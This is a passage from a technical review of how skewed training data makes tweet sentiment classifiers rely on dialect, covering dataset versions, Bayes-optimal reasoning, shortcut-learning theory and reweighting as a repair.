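Weights can also undo a skew that is already in the data. For a skew of s, each aligned tweet gets a weight of 1/(2s) and each misaligned tweet gets 1/(2(1 − s)). At a skew of 0.8, these weights are 0.625 and 2.5, which gives all four cells the same total weight. *Balancing out Bias* uses "reweighting" to mean undoing a skew in this way. Its formula divides 1 by the cell's share of the data, so the weights are 2.5 and 10, which have the same one-to-four ratio.

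Subsampling can also undo a skew. *Balancing out Bias* describes cutting every cell to the size of the smallest, which would leave 10,000 tweets per cell and discard 60,000 of the 100,000. The loss can be much larger when the data has many categories. When Han and colleagues equalised every combination of occupation and gender in the online biographies, about 5,000 of the 257,000 training examples remained.

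Weighting and subsampling give each cell the same influence on the average loss, but they train the classifier on different examples. Weighting a balanced set of 100,000 tweets to a skew of 0.8 leaves 25,000 different happy SAE tweets in training, each with a small weight, while the usual subsampled training set has only 10,000. Weighting would therefore keep the variety of misaligned tweets constant, and comparing classifiers trained in the two ways would give a rough idea of how much the scarcity of these tweets in subsampled data adds to the error gap.

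### Different datasets under the same names

Papers usually call these tweets Moji or DIAL, but neither name identifies a single dataset. Some recent work on concept erasure, which tries to remove a chosen attribute from a model's representations, uses versions without the 80/20 skew.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) used a version of DIAL with 175,996 tweets: 160,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 7,996 for testing. The paper describes this dataset as perfectly balanced across race and sentiment labels. The classifier results suggest that the four combinations of race and sentiment are equally common, though a 40/10/10/40 split would also fit that description. The classifier trained on the original representations had an accuracy of 75.8% and a TPR gap of 0.156, close to the 76% and 0.19 that *Null It Out* reported without a skew.

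*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a version called DIAL-Sentiment, in which 54.57% of tweets are happy and 36.93% are AAE. These two percentages barely constrain the correlation between dialect and sentiment, which could be anywhere from −0.84, if every AAE tweet were sad, to 0.70, if every AAE tweet were happy. The paper's DIAL-Mention data have equal totals for both labels.

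LabHC's *moji*, a dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face, keeps the natural imbalance of the tweets. At a confidence threshold of 80% for the dialect label, its cells are:

| | AAE | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 73,013 | 1,471,427 | 1,544,440 |
| Sad | 44,023 | 652,913 | 696,936 |
| Total | 117,036 | 2,124,340 | 2,241,376 |

About 62% of the AAE tweets are happy, compared with 69% of the SAE tweets. The correlation between AAE and happy sentiment is therefore about −0.03, and the 80/20 experiments replace this very weak correlation with a strong one in the opposite direction. Raising the threshold to 90% removes 58% of the AAE tweets and 46% of the SAE tweets.

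These counts also help explain the sizes of the balanced versions. A dataset with four equal cells can't be larger than four times the smallest cell, which here is 4 × 44,023 = 176,092. Saillenfest's version is 96 tweets short of that limit, and Elazar and Goldberg's training and development sets add up to about 176,000. All three datasets probably come from nearly the same tweets and are limited by the number of sad AAE tweets. The pool of 200,000 in *Diverse Adversaries* would need 50,000 sad AAE tweets, more than LabHC has at this threshold, so either the pool was filtered differently or the total is approximate.

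The differences change what a given score means. Guessing "SAE" for every tweet is right 50% of the time on the balanced versions, 63% on Simai and colleagues' version and 95% on LabHC's. An attacker that recovers dialect from a representation with 63% accuracy therefore shows that the representation leaks dialect on Saillenfest's data, but on DIAL-Sentiment it does no better than always guessing "SAE".

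## Why a classifier trained on skewed data relies on dialect

A classifier that uses dialect makes fewer mistakes on the skewed training tweets than one that ignores it.

### The best rule for the training data

The calculation rests on one assumption: happy tweets contain the same mix of strong and weak evidence of happiness in both dialects, and the same goes for sad tweets. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Write x for the evidence in a tweet's text and z for its dialect. Bayes' rule then splits the odds that the tweet is happy into three factors:

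P(happy | x, z) / P(sad | x, z) = [P(happy) / P(sad)] × [P(x | happy) / P(x | sad)] × [P(z | happy) / P(z | sad)]

The first factor is 1, because the training set has as many happy tweets as sad ones. The third depends only on the skew. AAE makes up a share s of the happy tweets and 1 − s of the sad ones, so the factor is s/(1 − s) for an AAE tweet and (1 − s)/s for an SAE tweet. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

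AAE: log-odds of happy = E(x) + log(s/(1 − s))

SAE: log-odds of happy = E(x) − log(s/(1 − s))

Here E(x) is the log-odds from the text alone. At a skew of 0.8, the adjustment for dialect is log 4, or 1.386. A classifier that labels a tweet happy whenever the total is positive is as accurate as any classifier can be on data with this skew. It labels an AAE tweet happy if the text alone makes happiness more than 20% likely, but an SAE tweet only if the text alone makes it more than 80% likely.

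Ordinary training teaches a classifier to adjust its sentiment odds for dialect, because doing so lowers the average loss on the skewed training data. On a balanced test set the correct adjustment is zero, but the classifier still applies the one it learned.

### A worked example

Suppose the evidence of sentiment in each tweet is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.6745 for happy tweets and −0.6745 for sad ones. A classifier that uses only x predicts "happy" when x is positive and is right 75% of the time. This is close to the 76% accuracy of the DeepMoji-based classifier in *Null It Out* when trained on unskewed data.

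For these distributions, E(x) = 2 × 0.6745 × x = 1.349x. Without considering dialect, a tweet with x = 0.5 is 66% likely to be happy. With a skew of 0.8, the best rule raises this probability to 89% if the tweet is in AAE and lowers it to 33% if it is in SAE, so it classifies the tweet as happy in AAE but not in SAE.

The adjustment moves the cut-off for "happy" from 0 to −1.386/1.349 = −1.028 for AAE and to +1.028 for SAE. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, the success rates are

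aligned cells: Φ(0.6745 + 1.028) = 95.6%

misaligned cells: Φ(0.6745 − 1.028) = 36.2%

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) is therefore 59.4 points. Accuracy is 0.8 × 95.6 + 0.2 × 36.2 = 83.7% on a matched test set and (95.6 + 36.2)/2 = 65.9% on a balanced one. The same steps give the other rows:

| Skew | Adjustment | Aligned cells | Misaligned cells | TPR gap (points) | Matched test set | Balanced test set |
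|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 83.5% | 64.6% | 18.9 | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 90.4% | 51.9% | 38.5 | 78.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 95.6% | 36.2% | 59.4 | 83.7% | 65.9% |

A small gain in accuracy during training can lead to a large gap between dialects. At a skew of 0.6, using dialect adds less than one point to accuracy on matched data, but the gap between the two dialects is 19 points. Above a skew of about 0.71, the classifier gets most misaligned tweets wrong.

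The gap grows by 19 to 21 points at each step. The correlation between dialect and sentiment also rises in even steps, so in this model the gap follows the correlation more closely than it follows the number of bits of information that dialect provides about sentiment.

### A classifier that receives the dialect label

The example assumes that the classifier is given each tweet's dialect. Han and colleagues built such a classifier in *Balancing out Bias*. Their gated model passes DeepMoji's output through one encoder shared by all tweets and another used only for tweets in the same dialect, then predicts sentiment from both. It needs the dialect label at test time as well as in training.

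After training at a skew of 0.8, the gated model scored 64.8% on balanced data, with a TPR gap of 65.2 points. The corresponding figures in the worked example are 65.9% and 59.4 points. An ordinary classifier without the label scored 71.6%, with a gap of 31.0 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference. The gated model has about three times as many parameters as the ordinary classifier, but an ordinary classifier with more parameters than the gated model had a gap of only 31.4 points.

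Han and colleagues attribute the large gap partly to standard training, which tends to amplify bias in imbalanced data, but the calculation leaves little of the gap for amplification to explain. If the text alone gave 74.2% accuracy instead of 75%, the best rule would match the gated model's 64.8% and have a gap of about 62 points. The remaining three points could come from amplification or from evidence that doesn't follow a normal distribution.

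The paper's text also states that gating raised accuracy on both datasets, but its results table shows a rise only on the biographies, from 82.3% to 82.4%, and a fall of almost seven points on the tweets. The results probably differ because of the test sets. Han and colleagues split the biographies at random, so gender and occupation are linked in the test set as they are in training, and a model can gain accuracy by using that link. The test tweets, however, are balanced. If the TPR gaps were equally large for happy and sad tweets, the gated model would have scored about 84% on a test set with the same skew as the training data, against 81% for the ordinary classifier.

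### Inferring dialect from the text

Most classifiers have to infer dialect from the text, which weakens the effect. Suppose a classifier guesses the dialect correctly 84.7% of the time, as Elazar and Goldberg's attacker did from DeepMoji's output, and that its wrong guesses are unrelated to sentiment. At a skew of 0.8, the share of happy tweets among those it takes for AAE is

0.8 × 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.153 = 0.708

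so the best adjustment shrinks from 1.386 to log(0.708/0.292) = 0.887. It also points the wrong way whenever the guess is wrong. In the worked example, the gap falls from 59 to 28 points and accuracy on balanced data rises from 66% to 71%.

These figures are close to the ordinary classifier's 31.0 points and 71.6%, but the match is partly coincidence. The worked example leaves out the gap that real tweet classifiers have even when their training data isn't skewed. Some tweets can also contain stronger evidence of dialect than others, and real classifiers can adjust their predictions to reflect that.

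Another test by Han and colleagues shows how much information about dialect the text contains without the label. They gave the trained gated model's two dialect encoders equal weight for every tweet. If the model had learned about dialect only from the label, the adjustments for AAE and SAE should have roughly cancelled out. The gap fell by more than half, but only to 30.2 points, about the same as the ordinary classifier's.

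### When the true signal is enough

The best rule depends heavily on dialect because the text is weak evidence of the emoji-based label. If the text alone gave 90% accuracy in the worked example, the gap at a skew of 0.8 would be 20 points. With 99% accuracy, it would be less than 2 points. However, networks also use spurious features in tasks where the true signal is nearly perfect, such as recognising a bird in plain view.

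Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, distinguish two situations. In one, as with the tweets, the best rule for the training data uses the shortcut. In the other, the true signal determines the label and the shortcut adds no information, so something else must explain why a model uses it.

One explanation involves *margins*. An example's margin is roughly how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two answers. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, training it for a long time by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce the loss) moves it towards the max-margin solution. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

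Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed why small weights can favour a spurious feature. They observed that separating more images requires larger weights, perhaps because a bigger sample contains more difficult cases. A classifier can therefore save on weights by using the spurious feature for the many aligned examples and the true signal for the few misaligned ones. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the misaligned examples by the true signal, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a spurious feature that takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

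1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

A stronger skew leaves fewer misaligned examples, which lowers r and raises w. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. If r is 1, w cannot be positive, so relying on the spurious correlation does not help the classifier.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found a problem that doesn't depend on this geometry. At the start of training, the average update to the spurious feature's weight is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of aligned examples. With p = s, this is the correlation between dialect and sentiment in the tweets. Later updates can remove the weight only very slowly. After training time t, the spurious feature's influence relative to the true signal is at most of the order of

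log(p/(1 − p)) / log t

The bound's numerator is the same log-odds term as in the best rule for the tweets, although here the best rule would ignore the feature. Halving the bound requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the aligned images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the misaligned ones ten to one. The networks then relied more on the spurious feature, even though copies don't change which boundaries separate the data.

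An experiment by Puli and colleagues shows how such a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 features of noise. The model classified every training example correctly by using the shortcut for most of them and memorising the noise in the rest. On new data, it was right on about 90% of the examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

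*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a related result for classifiers on top of a frozen text encoder. If a protected attribute helps with the training examples closest to the decision boundary, such a classifier will use features of that attribute even when the other features alone would give 100% accuracy.

These proofs apply only loosely to the tweet experiments. They cover long training on data that the true signal separates perfectly, while Han and colleagues stopped training when results on a development set no longer improved.

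### Simple and available features

Margins can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes learn a boundary with a smaller margin than was available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. They trained networks on data with one feature that needed a single straight cut and others that needed several, where each feature perfectly predicted the label. The networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling its values reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference.

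The result held even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another test, the simple feature could give only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Without it, the same networks learned the complex features perfectly.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from the same kind of normal distributions as in the worked example and made one feature more available by multiplying it by a large number. They then measured how much more each network relied on that feature than the best possible classifier did, and called the excess *shortcut bias*.

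Linear models had little shortcut bias. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function, which lets a network learn curved boundaries, was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. If a less predictive feature was available enough, networks relied on it more than on a more predictive one. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. In bird photographs, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds in unusual settings far more than it would have for the best classifier.

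By this measure, the gated tweet model has little shortcut bias, because the best rule accounts for nearly all of its gap. Ordinary tweet classifiers are harder to judge. Dialect may be the more available feature, since networks recover it from DeepMoji's output more accurately than sentiment. But the sentiment labels are noisy, which would lower accuracy on sentiment even if dialect and sentiment were equally easy to extract.

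### What networks learn first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network trained on data where the true signal is whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, but a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the share of examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 0% on those examples and 100% on the rest. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true signal if the shortcut were absent.

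According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a shortcut gives a classifier confident, correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples is almost flat, so training does little to make the classifier learn anything else.

A moderate skew has a smaller effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar used simulations and a simplified calculation to study training with a fixed share λ of misaligned examples. Before the network learns the true signal, the shortcut's contribution to its output settles at log((1 − λ)/λ). When 20% of examples are misaligned, as in the tweets at a skew of 0.8, this value is 1.386, which equals the adjustment in the best rule. The true signal eventually overtakes the shortcut, but the network keeps the shortcut in a separate set of units.

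In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain why the shortcut may keep its influence. They study linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. The networks learn the features of larger clusters faster and give them more weight at the end of training. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, the final weight of a cluster with share π and variance σ² is π/(σ² + π). With a variance of 1, a cluster holding 40% of the data gets a weight of 0.29 and one holding 10% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get a weight of 1, so cluster size affects the final weight only when examples within a cluster differ. The effect can persist when training limits the margins, so Lim and colleagues conclude that margins are not the only major cause.

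The training method also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts in the long run, while using small random batches favours the true signal. Their theory assumes that the network already has separate parts for the shortcut and the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also uses batches, but large ones, and the network still relies on the shortcut when misaligned examples are rare enough. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, relied less on a simple spurious feature than networks trained with plain gradient descent on batches. Han and colleagues trained their tweet classifiers with Adam. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity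 Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function changed which features a network used but did not eliminate shortcut learning.

For the tweets, such changes can remove only the classifier's reliance on dialect beyond that of the best rule. The rest remains because it improves the classifier's predictions on the training data.

### Is "shortcut" the right word?

Li and colleagues point out that shortcuts have no single formal definition, but several definitions fit the tweet classifier. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in deployment. Assuming conditional independence, dialect meets this definition whenever the training skew is not 0.5 and the test data is balanced. The worked example also fits the definition by Geirhos and colleagues,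 since accuracy falls from 84% on matched data to 66% on balanced data.

Other definitions don't fit this case. The best rule has no shortcut bias as Hermann and colleagues define it, because they measure bias against that rule. Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that always matches the true label, and the tweets may have no such feature because their emoji labels are noisy.

The word "shortcut" also suggests saving effort. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to shorten or merge sounds. The comparison suits a network that ignores a perfect signal because a cruder one is easier to learn. The best rule for the skewed tweets doesn't save effort in this way, because it uses dialect in addition to all the other evidence in the text.

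"Shortcut" is still a reasonable name for what goes wrong when the correlation disappears, as long as it doesn't imply that training failed. This matters when choosing a repair, because a better training algorithm or more data of the same kind might fix poor optimisation, but in the worked example either would bring the classifier closer to the best rule, which has a gap of 59 points. The gap would be just as large if the correlation continued in real use, even though the classifier would then be as accurate as possible.

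## What happens to accuracy and error gaps as the skew grows

In every experiment on the tweets, uncorrected classifiers treat the two dialects more differently as the skew grows. Accuracy rises with the skew in some papers and falls in others, mainly because the test sets differ.

### Balanced data against an 80/20 split

Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, from scratch on each version of their data. These are their results, in percent, for all four pairs of labels on development data. The "mention" classifier predicts whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

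| Main label | Protected attribute | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, 80/20 | Leakage, balanced | Leakage, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 | 79.5 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

The skew had the largest effect on the sentiment and race pair, in which sentiment is the hardest main label to predict and race is the easiest protected attribute. Networks trained to predict the protected attributes reached 83.9% accuracy for race but only 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. The gender and age results may have changed less because a classifier has little to gain from an attribute it can barely detect.

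The leakage figures are meaningful only because Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attacker on balanced data, even when the classifier had trained on skewed data. On 80/20 data, an attacker that could detect only sentiment, and was right 67.4% of the time like the classifier on balanced data, would reach

0.8 × 0.674 + 0.2 × 0.326 = 60.4%

without any information about dialect. Training the attacker on skewed data and testing it on balanced data could cause the opposite error. The attacker might learn to rely on sentiment, which would be useless in the test, and so understate the leakage. With balanced data at both stages, the rise from 64.5% to 73.5% means that the skew made the network record more about dialect.

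This finding doesn't carry over to classifiers built on a frozen DeepMoji encoder, whose output already contains plenty of information about dialect. In *Diverse Adversaries*, Han and colleagues used a linear attacker to recover dialect from DeepMoji's output with 92.1% accuracy. After they trained a classifier on that output at a skew of 0.8, the same kind of attacker reached 85.6% on the classifier's last hidden layer. The classifier had discarded some dialect information but still relied heavily on the rest.

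### How the test set changes accuracy

*Null It Out* reports the best-known series of results. Its classifier was a network with one hidden layer on top of DeepMoji, trained on 100,000 tweets at each of four skews. As the skew grew, accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, and the gap in true positive rate (TPR) rose from 0.19 to 0.45. Judging by accuracy alone, the skew appears to have improved the classifier while making it less fair.

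But, as explained earlier, the 84% almost certainly comes from a matched test set. Let a be the average success rate in the aligned cells and m the average in the misaligned ones. Accuracy is (a + m)/2 on a balanced test set and sa + (1 − s)m on a matched one, so

matched accuracy = balanced accuracy + (s − 0.5) × (a − m)

The last factor, a − m, is the average of the gaps for happy and sad tweets, provided both gaps favour the aligned cells. At a skew of 0.8, a matched test set therefore raises accuracy by 0.3 times this average. The more a classifier relies on dialect, the larger the increase.

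The last three columns of this table are reconstructed from the paper's accuracy and gap figures. The reconstruction assumes a matched test set and equal gaps for happy and sad tweets, both favouring the aligned cells.

| Skew | Reported accuracy | Reported TPR gap | Aligned cells | Misaligned cells | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.19 | 85.5% | 66.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 0.29 | 89.6% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
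| 0.7 | 81% | 0.38 | 92.4% | 54.4% | 73.4% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 0.45 | 93.0% | 48.0% | 70.5% |

On balanced data, then, the same classifiers would probably have lost 5.5 points of accuracy as the skew grew, rather than gaining 8.

A separate experiment supports this reconstruction. Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, trained a similar network on DeepMoji's output at the same four skews and tested it on data without a skew. The F-score, which combines the rates of missed tweets and false alarms and is close to accuracy on balanced data, fell from 0.76 at skews of 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.74 at 0.7 and 0.72 at 0.8. The average of the gaps for happy and sad tweets rose from 0.13 at a skew of 0.5 to 0.21 at 0.6, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.39 at 0.8.

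If we treat these F-scores as accuracies, the formula gives 76%, 78%, 80% and 84% on matched test sets, close to the 76%, 78%, 81% and 84% that *Null It Out* reported. The two papers seem to have found nearly the same behaviour but measured it on different test sets.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested classifiers on skewed data. In one experiment the skew was again 0.8, but 70% of the tweets were happy in both training and testing. The F-score was 0.83 and the gap 0.38, compared with 0.72 and 0.39 in the balanced test. The different share of happy tweets makes this comparison imperfect, but the result fits the expectation that a skewed test set raises the overall score and leaves the gap almost unchanged.

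Elazar and Goldberg published no TPR gap for their experiment, but the same formula gives a rough minimum. Their sentiment accuracy rose by 12.1 points, probably because the development data became skewed along with the training data. Training on skewed data is unlikely to have raised accuracy on balanced tweets above 67.4%. If it didn't, the gap was at least 12.1/0.3, or about 40 points.

### How fast the gap grows

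In *Null It Out*, the gap was 0.10, 0.19 and 0.26 larger at training skews of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 than at 0.5. In Subramanian and colleagues' series, it was 0.08, 0.17 and 0.26 larger. In both, the gap grows almost linearly with the skew, as in the worked example.

The sizes are similar too. When the classifier in that example has to infer dialect from the text, the best rule for the training data has a gap of 0.09 at a skew of 0.6, 0.18 at 0.7 and 0.28 at 0.8. A network could therefore produce the increases without exaggerating the bias in its training data, though the agreement doesn't prove that real networks follow this rule.

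As the skew grows, accuracy falls more in the misaligned cells (happy SAE and sad AAE tweets) than it rises in the aligned cells. In Subramanian and colleagues' results, again treating F-scores as accuracies, accuracy in the aligned cells rises from about 82.5% at a skew of 0.5 to 91.5% at 0.8. In the misaligned cells it falls from about 69.5% to 52.5%, which is little better than chance.

The decline could partly reflect the shortage of misaligned tweets in skewed training data, but the sampling method in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* largely separates this effect from that of the skew itself. Han and colleagues started with an 80/20 training set that had 10,000 tweets in each misaligned cell and drew from it with replacement to create other skews. A training set of 100,000 tweets with no skew needs 25,000 from each cell, so they had to repeat misaligned tweets, and about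 9,200 different tweets would appear in each misaligned cell. At a skew of 0.8, each of these cells would contain 10,000 different tweets if they used the original set, or about 6,300 if they resampled it.

The variety of misaligned tweets was therefore fairly similar in the two conditions. With no skew, the combined gap was between about 0.10 and 0.18 for every method tested, including ordinary training. At a skew of 0.8, the uncorrected classifier had a gap of 0.39 and an accuracy of 72.5% on balanced data. This increase of at least 0.21 in the gap must come mostly from the correlation rather than from a lack of varied examples.

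### Happy and sad tweets

Combined figures hide a difference between the two sentiments. The uncorrected classifier in *Diverse Adversaries*, which had two trainable layers on top of DeepMoji, scored 71.59% on balanced data after training at a skew of 0.8. Its gap was 31.81 points for happy tweets and 48.41 points for sad ones. (The paper calls the figure for sad tweets the TNR gap, for "true negative rate", because it treats "sad" as the negative answer.)

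These gaps average 40.1 points. By the formula above, the classifier would have scored 83.6% on a matched test set, again almost the same as the 84% in *Null It Out*.

The calculation assumes that both gaps favour the aligned cells, which can be checked against the paper's leakage results. If the classifier labels AAE tweets happy more often than SAE tweets, someone who saw only the labels could guess "AAE" for every happy tweet and "SAE" for every sad one. With an average gap of 40.1 points, these guesses would be right 50 + 40.1/2 = 70.1% of the time. Han and colleagues' attacker, which used the classifier's output scores, recovered dialect with 70.09% accuracy. If the two gaps had pointed in opposite directions, the same guesses would have been right only about 54% of the time.

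### Two figures for one baseline

Han and colleagues reused the same tweets in a later paper, *Balancing out Bias*. They again reported 71.6% accuracy for the uncorrected classifier, but a combined gap of only 31.0 points. The root mean square of the earlier gaps is

√((31.81² + 48.41²)/2) = 41.0

So the difference in measures can't explain the lower figure. The 31.0 also isn't the gap for happy tweets alone, since that would round to 31.8.

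Both papers also tested three methods for reducing bias. For all three, the root mean square of the earlier paper's gaps exactly matches the later paper's figures of 33.8, 22.2 and 18.5. The later paper therefore seems to have reused the earlier results, and only the uncorrected classifier's gap doesn't match.

The most likely explanation is a one-digit error that turned 41.0 into 31.0. Subramanian and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* all found a gap of about 0.39 at a skew of 0.8, which supports the higher number. If 31.0 is an error, it happened before the researchers calculated the summary score that combines accuracy and fairness, because that score also uses 31.0. But a single typing error wouldn't explain why the later paper gives a gap of 31.4 for a larger version of the uncorrected classifier.

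The choice of baseline affects other comparisons. With equal weight on its two dialect encoders, the gated model has a gap of 30.2 points. This is about the same as the ordinary classifier's gap if that is 31.0, but well below it if that is 41.0. A baseline of 31.0 would also make every method for reducing bias look less effective than it was. The 41-point figure is safer, and the 31.0 shouldn't appear in the same series as results from the other papers.

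### The gap that remains without a skew

Classifiers trained on balanced data (a skew of 0.5) still make different errors on the two dialects. The gap was 0.19 in *Null It Out* and 0.13 in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reported a gap of 0.150 and an accuracy of 75.8% for a classifier trained on unaltered representations of the DIAL tweets. These figures are nearly identical to Saillenfest's on an apparently balanced version of the data, so this classifier's training data was probably balanced too.

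Part of the gap may come from DeepMoji. In *Diverse Adversaries*, Han and colleagues divided DeepMoji's 64 emoji into happy and sad groups and used its emoji predictions to classify the tweets, without training on the skewed data. Accuracy was 61.4%, and the gap was 0.5 points for happy tweets and 18.0 points for sad ones.

The classifier trained at a skew of 0.8 had the same imbalance. Its gaps were larger than DeepMoji's by 31.3 points for happy tweets and 30.4 for sad ones. If DeepMoji's gap for sad tweets also favoured SAE, the skew added almost the same amount to both gaps, and the difference between them existed without it.

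Some evidence suggests that the gap does run in this direction, with classifiers more likely to label AAE tweets happy. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, an uncorrected classifier trained at a skew of 0.4 was fairer than one trained at 0.5. A skew of 0.4 makes AAE slightly more common among sad tweets, so it would counteract a tendency to label AAE tweets happy. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues discarded tweets from the 80/20 training set, and the gap was 23.2 points when they stopped at a skew of 0.5 but 11.8 when they went on to 0.4.

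The natural frequency of happy AAE tweets doesn't explain this tendency. In LabHC's version of the data, AAE tweets are slightly less likely than SAE tweets to be happy. If the tweets used to train DeepMoji had a similar mix, it would have favored the opposite tendency.

Differences in language could produce such a gap even if every label were correct and the classifier were as accurate as possible. Suppose 60% of AAE tweets contain mild signs of happiness that make them 60% likely to be happy, and the other 40% are 35% likely to be happy. Suppose also that 60% of SAE tweets are 60% likely to be sad, and the other 40% are 35% likely to be sad. Half of the tweets in each dialect are then happy. A classifier that always chooses the likelier answer gets 72% of happy AAE tweets right but only 52% of happy SAE tweets. For sad tweets, the figures are reversed. Both gaps are 20 points, although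 dialect and sentiment are uncorrelated.

Label noise that differs between the dialects could also explain the pattern in DeepMoji's own predictions. If people writing in AAE put sad emoji on cheerful tweets more often than people writing in SAE, a classifier that judged mood correctly would still have a gap on tweets labeled sad and little or none on tweets labeled happy. The researchers scored the predictions against those same emoji labels, so we can't tell from the pattern whether the encoder or the labels caused it.

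Whatever its source, the remaining gap is 42% of the gap at a skew of 0.8 in *Null It Out* and a third of it in Subramanian and colleagues' series. The increase of 0.26 in both series is therefore a better estimate of the skew's effect than the full gaps of 0.45 and 0.39.

Subtracting the gap at 0.5 is reasonable because the existing tendency and the skew seem to affect the gap in the same direction. At a skew of 0.2, the imbalance is as large as at 0.8, but AAE is rare among happy tweets, so the two would work against each other. The measured gap would then understate the effect of the skew, and subtracting the gap at 0.5 would understate it further.

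## What reweighting, adversaries and concept erasure repair

Developers can repair a classifier trained on skewed data by changing how much each training tweet counts, changing the training objective, or altering the classifier's internal representation after training. Researchers have tried all three methods on the tweets, mostly at a skew of 0.8. The uncorrected classifier scores 71.6% on balanced data and has a combined gap in true positive rate (TPR) of about 41 points.

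### Reweighting and downsampling

The average training loss is a weighted sum of the average losses L(y,z) in the four cells:

L = Σ [n(y,z)/n] × L(y,z)

Here n(y,z) is the number of tweets with sentiment y and dialect z. At a skew of 0.8, each aligned cell has a weight of 0.4 and each misaligned cell 0.1, so mistakes on happy SAE and sad AAE tweets add little to the training loss. Reweighting by cell makes the four weights equal.

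In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues explain why this should reduce the TPR gap. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer, so lowering its average within a cell tends to raise the TPR there. In the earlier worked example, equal weights also reduce the best adjustment for dialect from 1.386 to 0.

Reweighting raised accuracy to 74.0% and cut the combined gap to 21.5 points. Downsampling gave an accuracy of 71.9% and a gap of 23.2 points. Its accuracy is probably lower because it discards 60,000 training tweets. Reweighting reduced the gap by 19.5 points, about three quarters of the 26 points that a skew of 0.8 added in other experiments.

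Removing the correlation also makes the dialect label useful. The gated model, which receives each tweet's dialect as an input, had a gap of 65.2 points after ordinary training on skewed data. With reweighting, its gap was 13.8 points and its accuracy was 74.9%, both better than for the reweighted classifier without the label. The dialect input lets the model treat the same words differently in AAE and SAE, and after reweighting, dialect alone no longer helps predict sentiment.

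### Training past balance

Weights can also turn one skew into another. To make data with a skew of s behave like data with a skew of t, the weights are

aligned: t/s

misaligned: (1 − t)/(1 − s)

Going from 0.8 to 0.4 gives weights of 0.5 and 3, so AAE becomes slightly more common among sad tweets than among happy ones. With this target, Han and colleagues reduced the gap to 11.3 points by reweighting and to 11.8 by downsampling, while accuracy hardly changed, at 74.5% and 71.7% respectively.

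Overshooting probably helps because it offsets a tendency to label AAE tweets happy even when the training data isn't skewed. The right target therefore depends on the encoder and the labels, and need not be 0.4. Han and colleagues tried targets between 0.8 and 0.2 and chose 0.4 based on its test results, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

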